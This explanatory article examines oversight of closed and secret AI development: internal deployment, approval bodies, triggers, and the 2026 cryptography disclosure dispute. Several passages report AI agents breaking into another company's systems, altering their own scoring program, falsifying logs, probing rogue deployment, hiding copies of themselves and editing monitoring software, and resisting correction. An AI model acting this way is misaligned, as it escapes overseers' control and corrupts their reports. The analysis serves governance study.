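# Institutional oversight of secret and closed AI development

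## What a secret AI programme is and what oversight must do

Oversight of AI development means that people outside a development team check what the team builds, how it uses the result and whether it should continue. These overseers may be a company's directors, a regulator, a legislative committee, a court, an international inspectorate or a private testing firm. With most products, they can learn from customers, journalists and competitors, who have access to the product once it is on sale. But AI developers use some of their strongest systems internally for months before selling them, and may never sell them. Governments can go further and classify a project under the rules that cover weapons and espionage. Overseers then see little beyond what the developer chooses to show or is legally required to show.

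OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, according to *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published in November. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believe anyone can release these models safely. One proposal under debate is to keep future models internal, and some insiders want the companies to stop training new ones altogether. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, while Anthropic's replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills's sources are anonymous, so the report is good evidence of the debate but weak evidence of how many employees take each side.

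### Closed, secret and undeclared programmes

A programme can be known to one audience and hidden from another, so the word "secret" means little unless it is clear what is hidden and from whom. In a *closed programme*, outsiders know that development is happening, but the developer withholds the models, methods or results. In a *secret programme*, the developer hides the existence or true purpose of the work from people it affects. For example, if a data centre's owner says it serves customers but it actually trains a model for military planning, the programme is secret even though anyone can photograph the building. An *undeclared programme* is a secret programme that the developer hides from an overseer who has a right to know about it.

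| Case | Public | Legislature | Regulator or inspector | Rival states | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company uses an unreleased model in-house | Knows that the company builds models, but not what this one can do | Knows about as much as the public | Receives risk summaries where the law demands them | Know about as much as the public, barring espionage | Closed |
| A state runs a classified project | Knows nothing, or a code name | A few committees know, or only their leaders | Knows only if the state grants clearance | Know nothing, barring espionage | Secret |
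| A developer hides a project from an inspector | Knows nothing | Knows nothing | Receives a false or incomplete declaration | Know nothing, or receive the same false declaration under a treaty | Undeclared |

The company case is less tidy than the table suggests, because a company's programme can be closed while one of its models is secret. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. It was publicly known that OpenAI trained such models, which makes the programme closed, but the public can still be unaware of a particular prototype. Regulators may know little more than the public. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest developers, requires quarterly summaries of the risks from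 internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the state gets the summaries without the test data behind them and has no independent means of verifying either.

A classified project can be secret from the public and still have overseers. American law on existing secret programmes suggests how a government might divide the knowledge. Under FindLaw's *50 U.S.C. § 2426*, the country's nuclear weapons agency must notify the defence committees of Congress before it starts a special access programme, a project with tighter limits on access than ordinary classified work. The head of the agency can waive that rule on national security grounds, and then only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee need to be told. A similar rule for the intelligence agencies, in the legal text at govinfo, bars spending on a controlled access programme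 until Congress has been notified. On paper, at least a few elected people know about these programmes, however well or badly the arrangements have worked.

The hidden project differs from the other two because someone breaks a duty to report it. Suppose a developer must report its internal models to a regulator, lists three, and runs a fourth on separate computers. The fourth model is undeclared only if the law entitles the regulator to know about it, and the law is often unclear. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats as an open question how far the European Union's AI Act covers systems that a company uses only in-house. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the break-in at Hugging Face probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules, since the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. A developer that stays silent under such an exemption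 is keeping a secret but not running an undeclared programme, so an inspector has no breach to act on.

### Internal deployment, and why release is too late

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the organisation that built it, often before the system is released or without it ever being released. Researchers define the term differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, counts only systems that are available exclusively to the developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does "privileged tasks" such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining the developer's core infrastructure, even if customers can buy it too. The wider definition is better for oversight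 because it still covers this work after a model is released. Under the narrower one, a coding model that writes the software used to train its successor would stop counting as an internal deployment the day it went on public sale, even though its most consequential work continued as before.

Systems used internally can also be more dangerous than the versions customers get. Kwon and Casper describe companies using "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and letting internal systems change code or launch training runs. Few outsiders see any of this internal use. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public.

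Early AI safety procedures nevertheless consisted largely of tests shortly before release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the independent evaluation group METR, describes the risks such tests miss: thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, employees can misuse it, and it can misbehave during training or internal work. Training is also harder to undo than use, because a company can switch off a service, but the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learnt, can still be stolen when nobody is running it. METR still regards tests before release as necessary, since they guard against malicious customers. The Hugging Face break-in showed the limits of relying on them, because a model that was never going to be released took part in an attack on another company. If the companies adopted the internal-only policy that Mills describes, no model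 would reach the point of a release test.

An overseer can intervene at four steps. Before a training run starts, the overseer can block it. This is the only complete protection against theft of the model's weights, because they never exist, but the overseer has to rely on forecasts of what the model will be able to do. During the run, the overseer can test partly trained versions instead of relying on forecasts, and can halt training. Before internal use, the overseer can test the finished model and limit what it can access, such as the company's code or the internet. The fourth step is release, which *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, many as small as which incidents to class as minor.

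In practice these steps overlap. Kwon and Casper observe that developers can retrain and reconnect internal systems continuously, without the launch dates and version numbers that customers expect. Approval for internal use therefore needs a rule about which later changes require new approval. California's law and New York's similar RAISE Act both lack such a rule for the time between quarterly reports.

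### Three dangers

**Loss of control** means that an AI system pursues ends its developers did not intend and that they can no longer stop it. Stix and colleagues imagine a company that gives a capable system the broad task of improving AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developers give it more computing power and autonomy. Ethics reviews and human objections slow it down, and its results improve each time it gets around one of them. The process therefore rewards evasion, and eventually the system keeps hidden copies of itself and alters the software that monitors it. By the time someone notices, copies are running throughout the company and at its partners.

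The same report roughly calculates how little time people might have. It assumes that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result threefold each year, and that AI researchers raise this to ninefold. A threefold cut would then take six months instead of a year. The report calls this tripling the rate of progress, but strictly it is a doubling; tripling would mean a 27-fold cut each year, or a threefold cut every four months. The figures are only illustrative, but on these assumptions a six-month review would end what used to be a year of progress behind.

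The Apollo report of April 2025 could cite only clumsy scheming in controlled experiments. More evidence has emerged since. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a UN scientific panel, report that in the summer of 2026 agents under test at OpenAI altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared with it. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly robust against security measures. It expected that limit to weaken substantially within months.

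**Unchecked power for a small group** could arise even if the AI follows its instructions. Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. They use it to plan, to persuade and to find weaknesses in other people's computers, and they train hidden loyalties into systems that the armed forces later adopt. An ordinary coup needs many participants, any of whom may refuse or talk, but in this scenario the AI does their work. Outsiders may get no warning, because progress that comes from better software requires no conspicuous new data centre. The scenario is speculative, and the nearest thing to a precedent in their report is much smaller. The instructions for Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly told it at one point to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.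 The example shows how little effort it takes to bias a system that many people use.

**Theft or misuse** is the most familiar danger. A foreign intelligence service might copy a model's weights and run them without the developer's safeguards, and the developer could not recall the copy. Or an employee might tamper with training data so that each new model inherits a back door. Stix and colleagues mention both possibilities but leave them outside their main analysis. These risks complicate oversight because every extra person with access is another possible source of leaks, so secrecy provides some protection.

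Overseers need different information for each of these dangers. To detect a system that is escaping human control, an overseer needs logs that the system cannot edit. To guard against a group of insiders, the overseer needs to learn from someone other than the company's leadership who has access to the models and what hidden instructions the models contain. Protecting against theft starts with having security in place before training begins.

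### What a working check needs

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent or interrupt the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". These people must also answer for failing to act when they should. The paper distinguishes technical control, whether anyone can monitor or stop the system, from institutional control, whether somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide on using it. Whoever decides also needs to be competent.

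OpenAI's experience shows why. Its engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. They had the information and evidently could have stopped the test, but they misjudged what they were looking at. An outside overseer with the same alert and less knowledge of the system might well have done no better.

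*Information* is useful only if it is specific. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking how long agents run without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how many employees can use the unreleased models. *Competence* is expensive. One testing firm told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a suitably hard security test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a good result may be weak evidence of how they behave at other times.

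Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days for testing instead of weeks, and that they often share a single connection with other testers, with a limit on how much they can run.

*Independence* depends mostly on who can dismiss the overseer and who pays. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." METR acknowledges that this affected its own Frontier Risk Report. It let companies withdraw silently and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment.

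The last requirement is *authority to stop*. People often use the word "oversight" for three different powers. An adviser gives an opinion before a decision, and the developer may ignore it. An auditor examines the developer's past or current work and reports on it, perhaps in public. The report may embarrass the developer into changing course, but the work can continue. The holder of a veto can block a step by refusing consent. METR's assessment was an audit. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the plan to place embedded evaluators inside Anthropic an audit too, because it gives the evaluators no power to halt anything.

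Under the American rule on nuclear special access programmes, no such programme may start until 30 days after the committees receive notice, unless the agency's head grants a waiver. The rule gives the committees information and some time to act, but does not require their consent. Such a strong right to information is easily mistaken for a veto, but a committee that objects has to use other means, such as the budget, to stop a programme.

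Even a real veto can be ineffective. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a veto that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and they want developers to say so openly when they have one. Veto holders can also block only the steps they hear about. Kwon and Casper describe this problem as circular, because overseers need information that only oversight could compel developers to disclose. Under the federal bill they examined, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, officials could demand a company's code, data and model weights. But they would first have to know which company to investigate, and a system kept inside a company gives them no sign of where to look.

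## The case for secrecy and the case against it

Developers who limit overseers' access usually argue that openness would help thieves or rivals, and sometimes they are right. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this question mainly by distinguishing between kinds of openness. A developer can be open about its source code, its scientific results, its data, its safety techniques, the abilities of its systems or its goals, and Bostrom expected these to have different effects.

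Bostrom expected openness to do mostly good in the short term. He worried more about the period around the arrival of very advanced AI, when a leading developer might need to slow down for safety. A developer eight months ahead of its nearest rival could spend six months on safety tests and still finish first. If publishing its code and methods had cut that lead to two months, the same tests would let a less careful rival overtake it. Bostrom therefore thought that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race more dangerous, while openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good. But he also thought openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the technology, because others understand it too.

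### Three arguments for secrecy

Publishing a model's weights makes theft unnecessary, and anyone who learns the training methods can build a similar model for less. But secrecy can be better at keeping information from the public than from spies. In October 2026 the US authorities arrested an OpenAI employee and charged him over a hidden audio recorder, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that prosecutors later accused him of photographing confidential files and uploading others to Dropbox. These are allegations, and a recording of a meeting is very different from a copy of the weights. But if the allegations are true, someone with links to a foreign government probably knew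 more about OpenAI's internal work than most members of Congress did.

A defender of secrecy can answer that poor security is a reason to improve security, and that a spy who has to steal fragments still gets less than one who can download everything. That answer seems right for weights and methods. It is much weaker for facts a foreign intelligence service would learn anyway, because hiding those mainly keeps them from the public at home.

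Some findings are dangerous in themselves. A flaw in a common cipher is useful to any attacker who learns of it until people stop using the cipher. But secrecy means that fewer people check whether the finding is right. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks its researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other was on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither attack affected systems in use, so publication carried little risk.

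Outsiders could then test the claims. Anyone with the code can run the HAWK attack in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). The AES result is harder to demonstrate because it is a speed-up. A computer can check a proof of it, but a human expert often still has to confirm that the theorem states the intended claim. When a finding is secret, only insiders can check it in these ways.

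Security researchers often compromise by telling the people who can repair a flaw, waiting, and then publishing. This works when the flaw can be repaired and it is known who can repair it. For other knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more deadly, there may be no repair to wait for, in which case the argument for secrecy has no natural end date.

The third argument is that announcing progress speeds up a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of teams competing to build AI. In the model, the danger rises as the teams learn more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut its precautions.

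Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, once took a similar view of announcing milestones on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. His April 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, explains why he changed his mind. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what is happening even if the American public does not, much as the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

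This argument is persuasive about rival governments but less so about rival companies. An American developer probably cannot spy on a competitor as well as a state can, so the competitor's detailed results would show it which research had paid off. Investors who doubt that AGI is near might also spend more once somebody demonstrates it. Kokotajlo proposes publishing what the systems can do and why the developer thinks they are safe, which he expects would help rivals little. He does not measure how much an announcement speeds anyone up, and he says he is not confident. The fear of a race is still a good reason to withhold methods, but it is a weak reason to hide AGI's existence from citizens.

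### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expects leaders to lengthen that delay when AGI arrives, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and an order to stop. He also expects that fewer people will need to know about the system once AI does much of the research. Perhaps a few dozen employees would then have to work out whether the system is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

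Kokotajlo lists some of the questions this group might face. May the security team use the AI to find out which employees are leaking? If the company and the government disagree, whom should the AI obey? Should the developer pay for a costly redesign that would probably let people monitor the system's reasoning, if the system already seems to behave well? Each question mixes a technical judgement with a political one, and the people answering would have a stake in the result.

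Kokotajlo bases his safety argument on a distinction between two kinds of fault. With most faults, the system doesn't stop anyone from noticing and correcting them, so developers can learn by trial and error. With the other kind, the system tries to prevent its own correction. If it is more capable than its developers and they have given it wide access, one such fault could be enough for a catastrophe. He expects hurried development to produce at least a few of these faults. He compares AGI with SpaceX's Starship, whose engineers lost rockets despite having well-tested physics and detailed simulations. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a neural network will acquire in training.

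He estimates that openness would bring between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower to the search for such faults. The range is a guess, and adding people does not uncover proportionately more faults if they all lack the same evidence. An outside researcher who can only send questions to a model cannot read its training records or see what it did inside the company. But even if the estimate is wrong, a few dozen colleagues are likely to share assumptions that outsiders would question.

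The other argument against secrecy is that insiders could seize power, even if the AI is safe. Kokotajlo also describes a milder temptation. Insiders who took reckless risks might fear being charged if they gave up power, and ask their AI how to avoid prosecution. He used to think the remedy was for well-meaning people to build AGI first, but he now thinks events would be chaotic enough to tempt them too.

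What he proposes falls well short of publishing everything. Chief executives would promise not to train AGI in secret. Once a model passed a set score on certain tests, its developer would:

- publish the best results of its internal systems;
- give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to every model still in internal use;
- maintain a public safety case, a document arguing why the work does not endanger people, and let employees criticise it without clearing their words first.

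The weights would stay secret. Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner, though he thinks leaders tend to exaggerate this cost.

The plan for outside access is difficult to carry out because some developers use helpful-only models internally, which they could hardly give to ten thousand people. If outsiders receive a version with safeguards, they are studying a different system from the one that may be causing the trouble. Kokotajlo also concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions, though they would hear a wider range of views. In the terms used earlier, his plan adds many advisers and auditors, none of whom could veto a decision.

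### The cryptography dispute of 2026

The hardest recent case began in the summer of 2026. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the US government that they were making faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government systems, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

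The public did not know this for months. On 28 November, the mathematician John D. Cook's *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (2026) gave a reason to suspect that the labs were not withholding encryption breakthroughs. Four days later, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems in current use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). Cook had relied on public information, which turned out to be a poor guide.

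In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some existing cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines", and they announced no pause.

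Accounts differ on whether anyone had asked for a pause. VandeHei reports, without naming sources, that the Trump administration asked the companies to stop this line of work and that it is unclear whether all of them did. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA has since disputed reports that it made such a request.

A serious argument for a pause is that a discovery no one has made can't be stolen. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. Restricting who sees a finding lowers that risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the finding is still stored on a computer.

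The best-known reply is by Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports closer coordination with security agencies and caution in disclosing any discovery that threatens systems in use, especially when defenders need time to respond, but she opposes slowing the research. She argues that cryptography has earned trust by withstanding public attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and so has a commercial interest, but her argument does not depend on it.

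The joint statement provides some evidence for her view, since two companies found weaknesses independently. But both had some of the strongest models in the world, so it is hard to infer from their experience when a weaker laboratory could do the same. The disagreement is mainly about timing. A pause gains time for repairs if rivals are years behind and thieves are skilled, but it mostly deprives defenders of a warning if rivals are only months behind. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and many organisations will presumably take longer.

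Silence did harm even without a pause. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read once they have the means. Every month that organisations did not know they should hurry therefore added to the messages that someone may later decrypt.

The partial disclosure then caused confusion. On 30 November Anthropic had published an unrelated, theoretical attack on some of the new standards. On 2 December the NSA called for immediate upgrades and eight technology companies backed it, but officials said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes Bitcoin plunging and an official assuring people that they did not need to hoard food.

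Neither the companies nor the government would name the affected standards, and *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) found that dire speculation followed. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said publicly that he had been briefed but could not give all the details. He then advised people to assume that the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two very common methods. Attackers may have learnt as much as banks did from this remark, which Tsai also quotes.

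### Which facts need hiding

Much of the argument becomes easier when people ask about particular facts instead of whole programmes.

| Fact | What a thief or rival could do with it | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run a copy without safeguards | Keep secret, and let overseers test the model on site |
| Training methods | Build a similar system sooner or more cheaply | Withhold from the public, but show overseers |
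| A specific vulnerability | Attack systems that still have it | Tell those who can repair it, and publish after the repair |
| What a model can do | Learn what is achievable | Publish in general terms, without the details of dangerous abilities |
| That a programme exists | Usually little | Publish |
| Which body approved it | Almost nothing | Publish the name of the body, if not of each official |
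| Whether anyone halted it | Usually little | Publish, after a delay if the reason is itself dangerous |

The last three facts are also the ones citizens need to hold anyone responsible, but disclosing them can sometimes give away sensitive information. A programme's existence is sensitive if a state built it to exploit a weakness that rivals would fix if they knew about it. News of a halt can reveal that a model did something alarming. Disclosing that a finding exists also reveals more than disclosing that a programme exists. Once the NSA had confirmed that AI had found weaknesses in current encryption, every capable laboratory knew there was something to look for.

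In the cryptography case, the public still has no agreed answer on whether the government asked for a pause or whether any company complied. Answering yes or no to either question would tell an attacker almost nothing about how to break a cipher. VandeHei, who thinks the affair showed sensible governance overall, reports that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several models, and says the reason for keeping this secret is not entirely clear.

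### Secrecy from a cleared overseer

Good reasons for keeping information from the public often do not justify keeping it from an overseer whom the government has vetted to receive secrets. The fear of a race does not apply, because the overseer is bound to silence. The risk of leaks remains, but the developer can reduce it by letting the overseer read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies. Adding an overseer increases that risk proportionately more when only a few dozen people know of a project, but those are the projects that worry Kokotajlo most.

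The companies' own conduct shows that selective disclosure of dangerous findings can work. They told two government bodies about the weaknesses, and by early December at least one other company had received a briefing, yet the technical details had not become public. This is a single case over several months. Even so, a developer that says it cannot safely tell any overseer would have to explain why its secret is harder to share safely than a flaw in the encryption that protects the internet.

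A developer can reasonably object to a particular overseer, such as one with weak security or ties to a competitor, but that is a reason to find another cleared overseer. Fear that the overseer might stop the project is not a legitimate objection, though Kokotajlo suspects it would be a common private motive.

However, clearance does not make an overseer independent. Kokotajlo imagines a company deciding whether to tell the president about its AGI project. If it says nothing and an employee speaks out, the White House may shut the project down. If it tells the president early and asks for help in keeping the technology from China, he is likely to become an ally and regard the same employee as a traitor. He would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, since each could leak.

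The NSA's position in the cryptography affair raises a similar problem, because the agency breaks codes and so has an interest in learning of weaknesses before anyone repairs them. Its public call for faster upgrades suggests that it put defence first this time, but outsiders cannot tell whether it passed on everything it knew. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the leading models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. If so, no other agency could readily check its judgement, even with full access to the secret.

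## Bodies whose approval a developer must obtain

An *approval body* can stop a secret project because the developer may not take a defined step, such as starting a training run or using a new model internally, until the body consents. Other overseers may lack this power even if they know everything about the project. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, must approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States, however sure the company is of its own trials. No American agency has an equivalent legal power over the training or internal use of AI.

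Developers could also benefit from such a body. In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, the research group Forethought proposes that a responsible third party sign off on high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve AI capabilities rapidly. Each company would then have some assurance that its rivals were behaving responsibly, and so would have less reason to cut its own precautions.

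### How the procedure works

Review begins with a *trigger*, a fact that requires the developer to apply for approval. It might be the size of a planned training run, a test score or a plan to let a model do AI research. A trigger that is too narrow lets dangerous work go unreviewed, while one that is too broad overwhelms the body with harmless applications.

The developer then submits its evidence. Before a training run, this is mostly a forecast based on smaller models, along with a plan for protecting the weights. Before internal use, the developer can supply test results for the finished model and a list of the systems the model will be able to access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions. By that standard, risk summaries like those California receives would not be enough.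 The body would need the underlying results and the means to repeat some of the tests.

When the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be, the *burden of proof* determines whether a project goes ahead. If the body must show that a model is dangerous, doubtful projects go ahead, and the developer gains by testing less, since it holds nearly all the evidence. If the developer must show that the model is safe, doubtful projects stop, but nobody can prove that a new kind of system is safe in every respect. American drug law puts the burden on the company but requires it to show only, roughly, that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. An AI body could similarly require a developer to show that its monitoring catches a certain share of deliberately planted misbehaviour, or that a particular kind of attacker could not copy the weights.

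A body that can only approve or refuse will probably refuse too rarely, because each refusal may waste an enormous investment. An approval body therefore needs to be able to approve with conditions. For example, it might let a model write code but not launch training runs, or let fifty employees use the model for a month. It should also be able to suspend or revoke its approval if new evidence appears.

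The rules must also specify what happens when a deadline passes without a decision. The FDA uses both possible defaults. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after the agency receives its application unless the agency puts the trial on hold, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long that takes. If projects are approved by default, an overworked AI body will let risky ones through when it misses deadlines, but refusal by default allows officials to block a project without giving a reason. Refusal is the safer default for steps that are hard to undo, such as training a model whose weights thieves could copy. A short trial of a model on an isolated network could reasonably go ahead without a decision.

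A developer who is refused approval can usually appeal to a higher official or a court. Approval of a secret project is much harder to appeal, because the people the project endangers don't know about it. The American court that approves surveillance in closed hearings has the same problem. One remedy is to appoint an official with security clearance to argue against the developer, give that official a right to appeal, and keep the approved step on hold until the appeal ends.

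After approval, someone has to check that the developer does what it described. Approving a training run of a certain size has little effect unless someone compares the plan with the computing records, and conditions on internal use require logs that neither staff nor models can alter. Penalties also need to be large, because a company might pay a fine if it values a few weeks' lead over competitors more than the money.

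### Choosing the trigger

Most existing rules set thresholds by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one above 10²⁶. A developer can estimate this total before training starts, and an inspector can roughly check it from the number of chips and how long they ran.

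But a fixed threshold weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a level of ability that takes C₀ operations today will take C₀ / 6ᵗ after t years. The table applies this formula to a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today and compares the results with those for the slower threefold rate that Stix and colleagues assumed.

| Years from now | Operations needed, threefold rate | Operations needed, sixfold rate |
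|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At the sixfold rate, a developer could build an equally capable model below California's threshold almost immediately, and below the European one after about 15 months. At the threefold rate, getting below the European threshold would take about 25 months. Legislators could lower the threshold every year to keep pace, but then it would apply to more and more small developers. The calculation is simplified, since some improvements help large training runs more than small ones.

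Anthropic has provided evidence that this is already happening. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commentator backslashN adds that many used considerably less and that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply on the same page notes that the largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

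Under SB 53, a company with one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, but its quarterly summaries of internal risk cover only its frontier models. A very capable internal model just below 10²⁶ could therefore be left out. backslashN expresses more concern about treaties. Some proposals assume that inspectors can monitor every computing cluster big enough to train a dangerous model, which is much harder if smaller clusters are enough.

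A *capability trigger* measures the danger more directly. The developer must apply once a model can, for instance, find serious software flaws without help. But the full test can't be run until the model exists, which is too late to prevent the theft of its weights. Testing is also becoming harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, when METR tested public models for abilities that matter to AI research.

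One possible early warning is *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches the model to solve problems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to adopt common limits that depend partly on loss. They would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan agrees that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

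One drawback of relying on loss is that it does not reflect the later stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning. An approval body that looked only at loss would have treated the two models the same. Lorica adds that a limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

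Loss can also change faster than regulators expect. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. The logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterward. If a regulator had set a limit in 2025 that loss would have reached in seven years at the old rate, loss would reach it in one year at the new rate. OpenAI measured loss on a dataset from its own code, so an outside body would need access to that dataset, or a separate dataset, to check the results.

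A third option is to require approval when a developer starts using a model for particular work, above all AI research. The overseer then does not have to predict how capable the model is. California's bill SB 27, introduced in December 2026, combines this idea with others. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers could devote only a certain share of their computing power to such research. They would also have to wait a set period after last changing a model's weights before using the model to automate research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

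The clock restarts whenever the weights change, so a developer could not avoid the wait by continually retraining an approved model. But without changing the weights, it could still improve the software that lets the model use tools or work in teams. The bill imposes a wait and a cap instead of requiring anyone's consent, but an approval body could use the same trigger.

Such a trigger is weak because outsiders rarely see internal use. Overseers would need figures like those in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company allocates computing power. They would also need to define research, since an employee who asks a model to fix a bug in a training program is arguably using it to build its successor.

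It makes sense to use spending or compute to decide who must register, since both are known early. Capability and internal use can then determine when a registered developer must stop and apply for approval. This still misses a developer that reaches a dangerous capability with little spending or compute.

### The American review under Executive Order 14409

The closest thing to an American approval procedure for advanced AI is voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after cancelling a signing planned for 21 May. He changed his mind about the earlier, broader version, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to PBS, Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

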